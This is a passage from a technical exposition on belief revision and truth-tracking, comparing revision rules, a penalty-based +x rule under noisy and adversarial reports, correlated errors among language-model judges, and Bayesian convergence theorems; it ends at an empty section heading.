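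The +x rule, which adds x to the rank of every world that contradicts a report, can also succeed if x is large enough. Suppose that "network only", "disk only" and "both" start with ranks 0, 1 and 2, and that a complete stream mentions the disk fault once and then only the network fault. With x = 1, "network only" ends with rank 1 and remains more plausible than "both". With x = 3, it ends with rank 3 and the agent believes "both". If x exceeds every difference between the starting ranks, a single true report makes every world that contradicts it less plausible than the actual world. The agent then holds the same beliefs as one that uses conditioning.

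### Adding reports of what is false

Baccini and colleagues show that, despite this failure, natural revision identifies every world if there are finitely many worlds, all of them start tied in plausibility, and the agent can observe the denial of every observable sentence. Suppose the server agent starts with all worlds tied and can also hear "the disk is fine" and "the network is fine". After a report of a disk fault, "disk only" and "both" are tied as the most plausible worlds. A report of a network fault then leaves "both" as the single most plausible world, while a report that the network is fine leaves "disk only".

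The proof depends on the ties, which put the actual world among the most plausible worlds at the start. It stays there because it fits every report. A rival world drops below it when a report contradicts that rival, and no later true report can bring the rival back up. This works even without denials, and with infinitely many worlds, as long as each world has a finite set of observable sentences that are all true only in that world. In such cases, an agent could know for certain that it had found the truth.

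Baltag and colleagues had stated that natural revision fails even when the agent can observe denials. But the four-world example in their proof does not include the denials of its sentences, so it does not contradict the result of Baccini and colleagues.

The condition on the starting order is a serious restriction. If "both" is ranked last, the server agent still fails, because when both parts are faulty it receives the same two reports as before and never a denial. An agent that already has opinions also can't obtain the required ties by further revision, since natural revision never creates new ties.

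### Predicting or remembering

With infinitely many worlds, denials are not always enough for natural revision to converge. In the late 1990s, Kevin Kelly examined whether several proposed revision rules were good at finding true beliefs. He found that rules with a strict idea of minimal change suffer from "inductive amnesia", meaning that on some problems they can learn to predict future reports only if they forget earlier ones.

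For example, suppose an agent has a new disk of brand A or brand B. The first report states the brand. After that, the agent hears once a day whether the disk is working or has failed, and a failed disk never recovers. Each world specifies the brand and the date the disk fails, if it ever does. The agent should remember the brand and, if the disk will never fail, eventually believe that it won't.

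Suppose the agent uses natural revision and, after enough working days, believes the disk will never fail, whichever brand it is. Take a much later date, say day 1,000. The world "brand A, fails on day 1,000" fits everything an agent with a brand A disk has heard so far. Under natural revision, a world that reaches the top stays there as long as it fits each new report. Since this world is not at the top now, no report has moved it there. The same is true of "brand B, fails on day 1,000", so the two worlds are still in their original order.

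If the disk fails on day 1,000, the agent turns to the most plausible worlds in which the disk has failed by then. It can identify the actual world only if it originally ranked the version with the disk's true brand above the version with the other brand. No initial ranking does this for both brand A and brand B, so for at least one of them the agent will misremember the brand, lose its opinion about it, or get the failure date wrong. It can still predict correctly that the disk will stay broken.

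If the agent starts with all worlds tied, it remembers every report. But however long a disk works, infinitely many later failure dates remain tied with "never fails", so if the disk in fact never fails, the agent never comes to believe this.

Under lexicographic revision, an agent that initially ranks "never fails" first can expect the disk to last and still know its brand if it fails. This is because the brand report moves up all the worlds with that brand, including those in which the disk fails later.

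### True reports about the agent's own beliefs

So far, each report has had a fixed truth value in every world. But a report may also be about the agent's own beliefs, as when a teacher tells a pupil that their answer is wrong. *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (Baltag and Smets, 2011) studies what happens when an agent repeatedly receives true reports of this kind.

A report about an agent's own beliefs can become false because the agent accepts it. Smets gives the example "you are wrong about p" in *Learning by Questions and Answers*. An agent that accepts this corrects its belief about p and is then no longer wrong. For such reports, the success postulate should therefore require the agent to believe, after the revision, that the sentence was true when it arrived, not that it is still true.

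In Baltag and Smets's main example, a pollster called Charles believes that a voter called Mary will vote Democrat. If he learned he was wrong, he would sooner believe that she will not vote than that she will vote Republican. In fact, she will vote Republican. An informant repeatedly tells Charles, "Either Mary will vote Republican, or your belief about whether she will vote Democrat is wrong."

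This sentence is always true, because Mary will vote Republican. Its truth in the other two worlds depends on what Charles believes at the time. While he believes that she will vote Democrat, it is true in the world where she does not vote. Once he believes that she will not vote, it is true in the world where she votes Democrat. Under natural revision, this happens:

| Reports received | Charles's order | Worlds where the sentence is now true |
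|---|---|---|
| 0 | Democrat, no vote, Republican | no vote, Republican |
| 1 | no vote, Democrat, Republican | Democrat, Republican |
| 2 | Democrat, no vote, Republican | no vote, Republican |

After two reports, Charles is back where he started, and the cycle repeats forever. Any two successive reports are together enough to identify the actual world, since only "Republican" fits both reports. The pattern is the same as in the server example, with "Republican" in place of "both", except that here the cycle comes from repeating one sentence instead of alternating two reports.

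Under lexicographic revision, the same sentence leads Charles to the truth. The first report changes his order to "no vote, Republican, Democrat", and the second changes it to "Republican, Democrat, no vote", where it stays however often the report is repeated.

A more complicated sentence can make even lexicographic revision cycle, but only below the top of the order. Suppose the informant keeps telling Charles, "If you learned that Mary will not vote Republican, your resulting belief about whether she will vote Democrat would be wrong, unless she is in fact going to vote Republican." After two reports, Charles believes that she will vote Republican, and he keeps that belief. But "Democrat" and "no vote" swap places in the order after every further report, so his belief about what Mary will do if she does not vote Republican never settles.

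### Conditions for convergence

Baltag and Smets prove that with finitely many worlds, any stream of true reports eventually settles the beliefs of an agent that uses lexicographic revision, even if the reports concern its own beliefs. To see why, consider the group of worlds that the agent ranks at least as high as the actual one. A report that is false in one of these worlds moves it below the actual world, where it stays because every later report is true in the actual world. The group can therefore only shrink, and because it is finite, it eventually stops shrinking. From then on, every report is true in all the worlds in the group, so their order no longer changes. The agent's beliefs stop changing too, because they depend only on the most plausible worlds, which belong to this group.

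Conditioning also settles, since it can delete only finitely many worlds. For both rules, Baltag and Smets show what further conditions on the true reports ensure:

| Condition on the reports | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The beliefs settle, and the agent eventually believes every new report before it arrives |
| Together, the reports are enough to decide every question in the agent's language | The agent ends up believing a sentence exactly when it is true |
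| Each report tells the agent something it does not yet believe, until no such truth is left | The same, after finitely many reports |
| Each report contradicts something the agent believes, until it has no false beliefs left | All its beliefs are true, but it may have no opinion on some questions |

Unlike the universality theorem, these results hold for any starting order, so even an agent that ranks "both" first will find a single disk fault if someone also tells it that the network is fine. The conditions in the last two rows require an informant who knows both the truth and the agent's current beliefs, such as a tutor who keeps correcting a pupil's mistakes. An agent that reads whatever its sensors or documents provide can't count on having such an informant.

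None of these conditions guarantees that the whole plausibility order settles under lexicographic revision. Baltag and Smets prove that it does settle if the agent repeatedly hears the true answer to a single question that does not involve conditional beliefs. Reports that alternate between just two facts can keep the order from settling, as when the disk and network reports kept the two single-fault worlds swapping places below "both".

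The proof that beliefs settle also limits the number of surprises, meaning true reports that the agent does not already believe when it receives them. Each such report is false in at least one of the worlds the agent considers most plausible, and that world drops permanently below the actual one. With n possible worlds, this can happen at most n − 1 times, so an agent with 64 worlds can have at most 63 surprises. But any number of reports that the agent already believes can come between two surprises, so an agent that has not changed its mind for a thousand reports may still have to do so at the next one.

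## Convergence when some reports are false

The convergence theorems that assume every report is true do not cover an agent that receives even one false report. Whether such an agent can still find the truth depends on its revision rule and on whether the false reports eventually stop.

### A finite number of errors, all corrected

Baltag and colleagues study "fair" streams, in which only finitely many reports are false and a true denial of each one arrives later. They assume that the agent can observe the denial of every observable sentence, and that every true observable sentence eventually arrives. Lexicographic revision still identifies the actual world on every fair stream, from the same starting orders as before.

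Conditioning fails when some reports are false because it cannot restore possible worlds it has deleted. If only the disk is faulty, a false report that the disk is fine deletes the actual world. The correction then deletes every remaining world, leaving the server agent with none.

Lexicographic revision recovers from false reports that are later corrected because the order of two worlds depends only on the latest report that is true in one and false in the other. If no report has separated them, they keep their starting order. Suppose the agent hears a false report that the disk is fine and later hears the correction. The false report could only affect the order of worlds that disagree about the disk, and the correction or some later report now determines that order. The plausibility order is therefore the same as if the error had never arrived. Once every error has been corrected, the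 agent is in the same position as one that has heard only true reports.

The correction has to come after the false report. If the agent hears that the network is fine, then hears a false report of a network fault, and from then on hears only about the disk fault, it will believe forever that both faults exist.

Natural revision can fail even when every correction arrives. Baccini and colleagues give a counterexample that also works for the server if the agent considers a fourth possible world, in which nothing is broken. In fact, only the disk is faulty, and the agent starts by ranking all four worlds equally. In the table, "=" marks a tie.

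| Report | Order under natural revision | Order under lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Network fault (false) | both = network only, disk only = nothing | both = network only, disk only = nothing |
| Disk is fine (false) | network only, both, disk only = nothing | network only, nothing, both, disk only |
| Disk fault (true) | both, network only, disk only = nothing | both, disk only, network only, nothing |
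| Network is fine (true) | disk only = nothing, both, network only | disk only, nothing, both, network only |

If every later report repeats that the network is fine, the agent using natural revision never regains an opinion about the disk, even though it heard the truth about the disk after the error. No other starting order helps, because for these four worlds natural revision needs the four-way tie even when every report is true.

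### Why success becomes an obstacle

Most sensors and documents never stop producing errors. An agent that satisfies the success postulate then can't settle on the truth, because it believes each false report when it arrives. If every report has at least a 10% chance of being false, the agent has at least a 10% chance of holding a false belief after each report, even the millionth. This applies to every AGM revision rule, including lexicographic revision.

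Schwind and colleagues conclude that revision operators are unsuitable for finding the truth in these conditions. The agent needs a rule that lets many old reports outweigh a new one. Schwind and colleagues use the +x rule, which adds a fixed penalty x to the rank of every world that contradicts a report.

### A theorem for errors that never stop

Their theorem treats each report as a random set of worlds, namely those in which it is true. Let w\* be the actual world. The theorem has two assumptions:

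- **Reliability.** There is a fixed margin ε > 0 such that, for every report and every other world w, P(the report is true in w\*) − P(the report is true in w) ≥ ε.
- **Independence.** Whether one report is true in a given world has no influence on any other report, or on whether the same report is true in other worlds.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent believes exactly w\* approaches one as reports accumulate, for any starting ranks and any value of x.

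The theorem is related to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If independent voters are each more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, the chance that the majority is right approaches one as the number of voters grows. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* (2010) had already extended this idea to agents who pool their beliefs about many questions at once.

Reports can be reliable even if most of them are false. For example, the actual world may fit only 30% of them, as long as no other world fits more than 25%. But the reports must favour the actual world over every rival, which can be hard to achieve. Suppose only the disk is faulty, and monitors report only the presence of faults. Every report that is true in "disk only" is also true in "both", where the disk and network are both faulty, so the reports cannot favour "disk only" over "both". If all reports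 are true, the agent can avoid this problem by ranking "disk only" above "both" at the start. If some are false, each false report of a network fault moves "both" closer to the top, and no true report reverses this.

### The proof as a random walk

Take one rival world w and follow the gap between its rank and that of the actual world, κ<sub>n</sub>(w) − κ<sub>n</sub>(w\*), where n is the number of reports so far. Each report changes the gap in one of three ways:

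- by +x if the report is true in w\* and false in w
- by −x if it is false in w\* and true in w
- by 0 if it is true in both or false in both

By reliability, each report raises the gap by at least xε on average. The gap is therefore a random walk with an upward drift. After n reports it has grown by at least nxε on average, while random fluctuations grow only in proportion to the square root of n, so the drift eventually outweighs them.

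Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, makes this precise. Let S<sub>n</sub> be the total change in the gap after n reports. For any number C below nxε,

P(S<sub>n</sub> ≤ C) ≤ exp(−(nxε − C)² / (2nx²))

For each rival, the right-hand side approaches zero as n grows. The chance that at least one rival is still level with or ahead of the actual world is at most the sum of the chances for each rival. That sum also approaches zero because there are finitely many worlds.

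The proof uses independence only between different reports, so the theorem still applies when reports violate the rest of the independence assumption, as ordinary sentences do. For example, a report of a disk fault is always true in "disk only" and "both" together.

### How many reports the agent needs

Schwind and colleagues calculate the bound for x = 1, a margin of 0.2 and a target gap of 10. The second column below gives their figures, which are for a single rival. Six basic sentences give 64 worlds, so the actual world has 63 rivals, and the bound for all of them together is 63 times as large. The last column gives the corresponding bound on the chance that the agent does not believe exactly the actual world. Any positive gap is enough for it to hold that belief. All the worlds start with equal ranks.

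| Reports | One rival, gap of 10 or less | Any of 63 rivals, gap of 10 or less | Any of 63 rivals, no positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | no information | no information |
| 200 | 0.11 | no information | no information |
| 300 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.0022 | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.0003 | 0.019 | 0.003 |

"No information" means the calculated bound is above 1, which every probability satisfies. After 300 reports, a gap of 10 over one given rival is almost certain, but the corrected bound guarantees almost nothing about having that gap over all 63 rivals at once.

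Setting C to zero and solving for n shows that, with M rivals, the agent believes exactly the actual world with probability at least 1 − δ once n reaches (2/ε²) · ln(M/δ). For 63 rivals, a margin of 0.2 and 99% confidence, that is about 440 reports. With 30 basic sentences, and so more than a billion worlds, it is still only about 1,270 at the same margin and confidence. Reducing the margin has a larger effect, and a margin of 0.05 raises the figure for 63 rivals to about 7,000. A bad starting order also adds a delay. If the actual world starts d ranks behind a rival, the drift needs about d/(xε) reports to make up the difference.

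The bound also implies that, with probability one, the agent fails to single out the actual world only finitely many times, so its beliefs eventually settle on the truth. The theorem does not state this stronger result, but it follows from the Borel–Cantelli lemma because the chance of error shrinks exponentially and so has a finite sum over all future steps. With 64 worlds that start tied and a margin of 0.2, the chance that the agent fails to single out the actual world at any point after 1,000 reports is below one in 100,000. A designer needs to know the margin to calculate this chance.

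### What the simulations add

Convergence is usually faster than the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, because that bound allows for the worst case. Schwind and colleagues simulated the rule with six basic sentences, x = 1 and all worlds tied at the start. Each report was true in the actual world with probability p and in each other world with a lower probability q. Convergence again means 50 correct steps in a row, and the convergence time is the first of those steps.

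Convergence took fewer than 200 reports on average once the margin p − q exceeded 0.1, and fewer than 50 at 0.2. These averages are not directly comparable with the 440 reports needed for 99% confidence. In a separate experiment with a random q for each sequence, the average gap between the actual world and its closest rival grew roughly linearly, as expected from a steady drift.

For a given margin, convergence was slowest when p was near one half, where each selection is least predictable. It was surprisingly fast when p was low, partly because of the set-up. The program discarded any report that was true in no world and drew another, which Schwind and colleagues acknowledge may favour the actual world. With p = 0.21 and q = 0.01, about 42% of the reports drawn are true in no world, and discarding them raises the margin from 0.20 to about 0.34.

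### Copied and correlated reports

The simulated reports were independent, but real ones often share a source. If each report arrives as ten copies, 500 messages contain only 50 independent reports. The agent still converges but needs ten times as many messages. If every message is a copy of the same original, the agent's final belief depends entirely on whether that original was true. Each copy may satisfy the reliability assumption on its own, so checking reports one at a time would not reveal the shared source.

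Many cases fall between these extremes. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) starts from a model in which an opinion leader sways voters. It then expresses the leader's influence as covariance and correlation, the usual statistical measures of dependence. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), groups of correlated voters can still find the truth if their average covariance becomes small as the group grows.

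The same condition is enough for the +x rule. The variance of the average step, S<sub>n</sub>/n, equals the average covariance over all pairs of steps, including each step paired with itself. If this variance approaches zero while the average drift stays at or above xε, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the chance of a non-positive total also approaches zero, so the steps need not be fully independent. But if every pair of steps keeps the same positive correlation, the variance does not vanish, and extra reports eventually stop helping.

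Reports from several language models are a practical example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the three answers are treated as three worlds with equal starting ranks, an agent using the +x rule believes the answer with the most votes, so Kohli's panel applied the same rule except in ties.

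The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Kohli expresses the dependence as an effective number of votes:

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. Other established ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

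These models are older than today's best, but higher accuracy alone may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that any method that selects one of the models' answers must fail when all of them are wrong. On open-ended mathematics and coding questions, and on science questions without answer choices, all the models were wrong 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations implied.

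### When reliability fails on a particular question

Independent reports can also mislead the agent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates from 15 models. Repeated answers to the same question scattered almost independently around their average, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average was often wrong, and different models tended to be wrong in the same direction. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases.

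On such a question, the reliability assumption fails. If a false world fits the reports more often than the actual one by a fixed margin, the random walk drifts downward, and the same proof shows that the agent's chance of believing the truth approaches zero. Asking the models again then only makes the agent more confident in its mistake. The theorem requires reliability on the question at hand, which a good average record over many questions doesn't establish.

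### Reports from an adversary

An adversary can submit reports that are always true in one chosen rival world and false in the actual one. Each such report reduces the gap by x, while an honest report increases it by xε on average. If the adversary supplies a fraction a of all reports, the average change is at least x((1 − a)ε − a), which is positive only if

a < ε / (1 + ε)

With an honest margin of 0.2, the agent can tolerate an adversary who sends less than one report in six. Even with a perfect margin of 1, the limit is one half. Below the limit, the adversary's strategy makes no difference as long as the honest reports remain independent, because no single report can do more than x of damage. Sending the last report gives the adversary no advantage, because order doesn't matter under the +x rule.

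The protection depends on limiting the adversary's share of the messages. The rule counts messages, so a thousand messages from one person with a thousand accounts count as much as one message from each of a thousand witnesses.

### Sources that do not know everything

If the agent knows how its sources go wrong, it may not need their errors to be random. *Truth-tracking with Non-expert Information Sources* (Singleton and Booth, 2024) assumes that each source eventually reports everything it considers possible and nothing else. False reports can then continue forever, but they come only from a lack of expertise.

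In their example, a doctor can tell whether a patient has at least one of two conditions, but not which. A technician can test only for the first. If the patient has only the second condition, the doctor's reports leave three possibilities: the first condition, the second, or both. The technician's reports rule out the first condition, which leaves only the second. If another patient has both conditions, the reports do not settle whether that patient has the second, but they do indicate that the technician can't detect it.

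Copied reports do no harm in this setting because repeating a report does not give it more weight. But the agent assumes that each source reports every possibility it cannot rule out, and a source that states only its best guess violates this assumption.

### Learning from real data

Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change as Learning* (2025), tried an operator of this kind on real data. They used the +x rule with x = 1 to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into two groups. Each world is a possible description of a case, and a low rank means the case probably belongs to the positive group. A positive example favours its own description most and similar descriptions somewhat less, and a negative example does the reverse. The program then sets the cut-off rank that best separates the positive training examples from the negative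 ones.

On 58 public datasets, the classifier performed about as well as Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and worse than methods such as neural networks. It was slightly better than the other methods at finding positive cases, which is useful when missing one has serious consequences. The order of the training examples did not affect the result.

The classifier also does not store a rank for every world, because it can calculate a description's rank from the stored examples. Up to a constant, the rank is the number of features in which the description differs from the positive examples plus the number it shares with the negative ones. This makes the method practical but limits what it can learn, because each feature contributes separately. With yes-or-no features, the classifier cannot learn a rule such as "positive if exactly one of these two features is present", however many examples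 it receives. Naive Bayes has the same limitation, which may partly explain their similar results.

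## What probability theory guarantees

A plausibility order records which worlds are more plausible than others, but not by how much. A Bayesian agent gives each world a probability instead. Coherence is the counterpart for probabilities of consistency for belief sets. The agent's probabilities are coherent if none is negative, those of all the worlds add up to one, and the probability of a sentence is the total for the worlds where it is true.

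### Conditioning gives the same result in any order

When a Bayesian agent learns some evidence e, it deletes the worlds where e is false and rescales the rest so that they add up to one again. The new probability of a hypothesis h is

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e)

The rescaled numbers are still coherent, and this remains true after any number of updates, provided that the agent never has to divide by zero. If the agent learns e₁ and then e₂, the probability of h becomes

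P(h and e₁ and e₂) / P(e₁ and e₂)

Swapping e₁ and e₂ does not change this formula. The formula holds for every h, so two agents with the same starting probabilities and the same evidence will also respond identically to whatever they learn next.

Suppose the server agent gives "network only" a probability of 0.7, "disk only" 0.2 and "both" 0.1. If it treated contradictory reports as certain, it would again be left with no worlds. It can avoid this by conditioning on the fact that a report arrived, since "the monitor reported a disk fault" is true even if the monitor was wrong.

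Suppose each monitor raises an alarm with probability 0.9 if its part is faulty and 0.1 if it is not, and the two monitors err independently.

| World | Start | After a disk alarm | After a network alarm as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Disk only | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The last column is the same if the network alarm comes first. Friedman and Halpern had sketched this treatment of noisy observations.

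Each alarm multiplies the odds between two worlds by a fixed number, here 9, 1 or 1/9. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the +x rule is often conditioning written in logarithms. The worlds with the lowest rank are the most probable ones if the starting ranks match the starting probabilities and every report is more likely, by a fixed factor, in the worlds that fit it than in the others.

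### An agent's expected future probability is its present one

Before any evidence arrives, an agent can work out what probability it would give h after each possible result, and how likely each result is. The average of these future probabilities, weighted by how likely they are, equals the present probability:

Σ P(e) · P(h | e) = Σ P(h and e) = P(h)

The sums run over all possible results e. The server agent gives a disk fault a probability of 0.3. It expects a disk alarm with probability 0.34, which would raise the probability of a fault to 0.79, and no alarm with probability 0.66, which would lower it to 0.05. The weighted average of 0.79 and 0.05 is 0.3.

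A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the term "Bayes plausible" for a distribution of future beliefs whose average equals the current belief. An agent that expects the next report to make it more confident should already be more confident. Checking this does not require knowing the truth, so it is a convenient test for language models.

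The martingale property also limits how much an agent's opinion can fluctuate. Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the expected square of the overall change, which is at most p(1 − p) for a probability that starts at p. For the disk fault, this limit is 0.21. A change of 0.1 or more has a square of at least 0.01, so the agent expects at most 21 such changes, however many reports it receives.

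Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem also implies that the agent's probability for h approaches a limit with probability one. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain that its opinion will settle, with later changes becoming negligible. But the limit may be 0.3 if the reports contain no information about the disk. The agent's certainty is also calculated from its own probabilities.

### Doob's theorem and the truth

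Suppose an agent knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. Heads is three times as likely under 0.75, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 3, and each tail multiplies them by 1/3. If the agent starts with even odds, the odds after any number of tosses are 3 to the power of (heads − tails). If the true chance is 0.75, heads minus tails grows by an average of 0.5 per toss, and the agent's probability for the true value approaches one.

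Doob proved a much more general result in 1949. In the version given by Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, the main assumptions are these:

- The agent has a prior, meaning a starting probability distribution, over a set of hypotheses.
- Each hypothesis determines how likely every possible observation is, and the observations are independent draws from the distribution that the true hypothesis specifies.
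- No two hypotheses specify the same distribution. This is called identifiability.

There is then a set of hypotheses with prior probability one on which the agent succeeds. If any hypothesis in this set is true, the agent's probability for every neighbourhood of it approaches one, except on data streams that have probability zero under that hypothesis.

In outline, the martingale theorem shows that the agent's probabilities approach those it would have if it could see the entire infinite stream. From that stream, the agent could learn how often each observation occurs in the long run, and by identifiability only one hypothesis fits those frequencies. Most of Miller's work goes into the technical step of showing that the rule for identifying the hypothesis from the stream is regular enough for probability theory to handle.

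If the hypotheses form a finite list and each has a positive prior probability, the theorem has no exceptions, because even one exception would have positive probability. The agent then finds the truth whichever hypothesis is true. A server agent that used a plausibility order and ranked "both" first could never identify a single disk fault from disk reports alone. An agent with probabilities can do so if it knows that, with two faults, only half the reports would concern the disk. Each disk report is then twice as likely under "disk only" as under "both", so ten in a row multiply the odds in favor of "disk only" by 1,024. The agent learns from the absence of network reports, which requires it to know how often each kind of report arrives under each hypothesis.

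With infinitely many hypotheses, exceptions can matter. A prior that puts all its probability on one hypothesis satisfies Doob's theorem, although the agent can never learn that any other hypothesis is true. Miller replies that a sensible prior makes the exceptions rare. If a hypothesis consists of finitely many numbers and the prior spreads its probability over all their possible values, the exceptions have zero volume. But Miller accepts that no one can use the theorem to determine whether a particular hypothesis is an exception. According to *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025), later researchers added conditions for this reason. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) suggests that Doob's result may be enough for a Bayesian, but that a frequentist, who wants beliefs to converge on the truth whichever hypothesis is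 true, needs a more restricted choice of prior.

David Freedman showed in 1963 that in repeated trials with finitely many possible outcomes, such as throws of a die, an agent can learn a hypothesis if and only if its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis. He also showed that this condition is not enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses, some prior meets the condition for the first but makes the agent increasingly certain of the second when the first is true.

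### When two agents come to agree

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two agents with different priors will often end up agreeing if they see the same data. The observations don't have to be independent. Let P and Q be the two agents' probabilities for infinite streams of observations. The theorem assumes that whenever P gives an event probability zero, Q does too, a condition called absolute continuity. Let dₙ be the largest difference, after n observations, between the probabilities the two agents give to the same future event. Then dₙ approaches zero with probability one according to Q. If the assumption also holds with P and Q swapped, both agents are certain that they will end up agreeing.

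The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio of Q's probability for the data so far to P's. This ratio is a martingale under P and converges to a limit that is positive under Q. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, new data no longer favour one agent over the other, so the two must be making nearly the same predictions.

Agreement can be slow. In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic starts by giving heads a probability of 1/9 and an optimist gives it 8/9. After 600 simulated tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.65, their probabilities for the next toss differed by only about 0.01. But dₙ, the total variation distance between their forecasts of all future tosses, had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still disagreed about the exact long-run share of heads. By QuantEcon's approximation, 5.85/√n, dₙ would take about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01.

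If one agent is certain that a coin's bias is 0.25 and another is certain that it is 0.75, no data will make them agree. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for this kind of agreement. Vovk's *Convergence of opinions* (2023) tests the forecasters instead of assuming absolute continuity. Either their forecasts converge or the data discredit at least one forecaster, in the sense that someone betting at that forecaster's odds could make unlimited money. Two agents can still agree on something false if neither considered the truth possible.

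### Is it arrogant to be certain of success?

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that the convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesians because the agent's own prior determines which failures count as negligible. Belot imagines an agent that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence is eventually constant, meaning that from some point on every digit is the same. No finite amount of data can settle this. Belot calls an agent open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some continuation would bring its probability for "eventually constant" to at least one half and another would take it below one half.

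Anyone who knows an open-minded agent's prior can keep the agent from ever settling on an answer, whichever answer is correct. They show it digits that raise its probability for a hypothesis to one half or more, then digits that lower that probability again, and repeat this forever.

On topologically typical data sequences, an open-minded agent never makes up its mind, even though it must assign probability one to reaching the truth. "Typical" here means that the exceptions form a countable union of sets, each of which further data could always rule out, whatever the data so far.

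Belot accepts that other methods do no better on this problem, but objects that a Bayesian agent isn't allowed to think it might fail. Belot also considers the reply that rational agents should not be open-minded in this sense, and answers with a problem that affects every prior. In this problem, a forecaster announces the chance of snow each day, and it snows exactly when the forecast is below one half. The forecasts never match the weather, although the forecaster was certain that they would in the long run.

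Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* quotes the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who argues that it makes no sense for an agent to ask why the truth should lie outside a set of probability zero, because that probability is the agent's own degree of belief. This explains why the agent has no doubts, but gives a designer no reason to share its confidence.

Another reply weakens the rules of probability by dropping countable additivity, which requires the probability that any one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that Bayesians who reject this requirement can be less than certain of reaching the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that their probabilities can be deceptive, converging to certainty in a false hypothesis, and that calling such an agent modest is at least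 problematic.

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, instead interprets convergence as a claim about large but finite numbers of observations, which removes most of the difficulty. This seems the best reply for anyone building an agent, since no agent will ever observe an infinite sequence. Zaffora Blando shows that whether the objection applies also depends on the question. For several classes of questions that are close to being decidable from finite data, success is typical in the topological sense too, but every sufficiently complex class includes questions for which it is not. If the agent has a finite list of identifiable hypotheses, all with positive probability, it will succeed whichever of them is true, though the greater danger is that none of them is true.

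### When no hypothesis is true

Suppose the agent still allows only biases of 0.25 and 0.75, but the coin is fair. Each toss again multiplies the odds by 3 or 1/3, but now both are equally likely. The lead of heads over tails is a random walk with no drift, which returns to zero infinitely often and exceeds every limit in both directions, so the odds never settle. A lead of five in either direction makes the agent more than 99% certain of one bias, and this happens infinitely often for each bias.

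As the tosses accumulate, the agent becomes more likely to be nearly certain of something false. The chance that it is more than 99% certain of one of the two false hypotheses is 62% after 100 tosses and 96% after 10,000.

This does not contradict the martingale theorem, which uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.75 to the coin having a bias of 0.75. A head would raise this probability to 0.9, and a tail would lower it to 0.5. The agent expects heads with probability 0.625, so its average future probability is 0.75, as the theorem requires. If the coin is actually fair, the true average is 0.7.

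Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that an agent without a true hypothesis will, under certain conditions, eventually concentrate its probability on a particular set of hypotheses. If the set contains more than one, its probabilities need not converge at all. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, identify these as the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a coin with true bias p and a hypothesis q, this divergence is

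p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the coin is fair, the divergence is about 0.144 for both of the agent's hypotheses, a bias of 0.75 and a bias of 0.25, so the agent never settles on either. If the true bias is 0.6, the divergence is 0.054 for 0.75 and 0.274 for 0.25, and the agent becomes permanently certain that the bias is 0.75, which is false.

The same thing happens when statisticians compare whole models. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) describes a case in which two models are equally wrong, but a large dataset makes the analyst almost certain of one of them, and chance determines which. This happens because the evidence grows in proportion to the number of observations, which magnifies accidental differences. But removing this growth would make it harder for an agent to detect very small real differences.

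Adding the missing hypothesis, that the coin is fair, solves the coin problem. If 50 of 100 tosses are heads, the data favour a fair coin over either of the other two biases by (4/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.8 million to one, so even a starting probability of 1% for "fair" would be ample. Without that hypothesis, the agent's odds are exactly even after those 100 tosses and it detects no problem, although under each of its hypotheses the chance of getting that number of heads was about one in 22 million. The agent misses this because conditioning only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another and doesn't test the list as a whole.

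### Evidence that is itself uncertain

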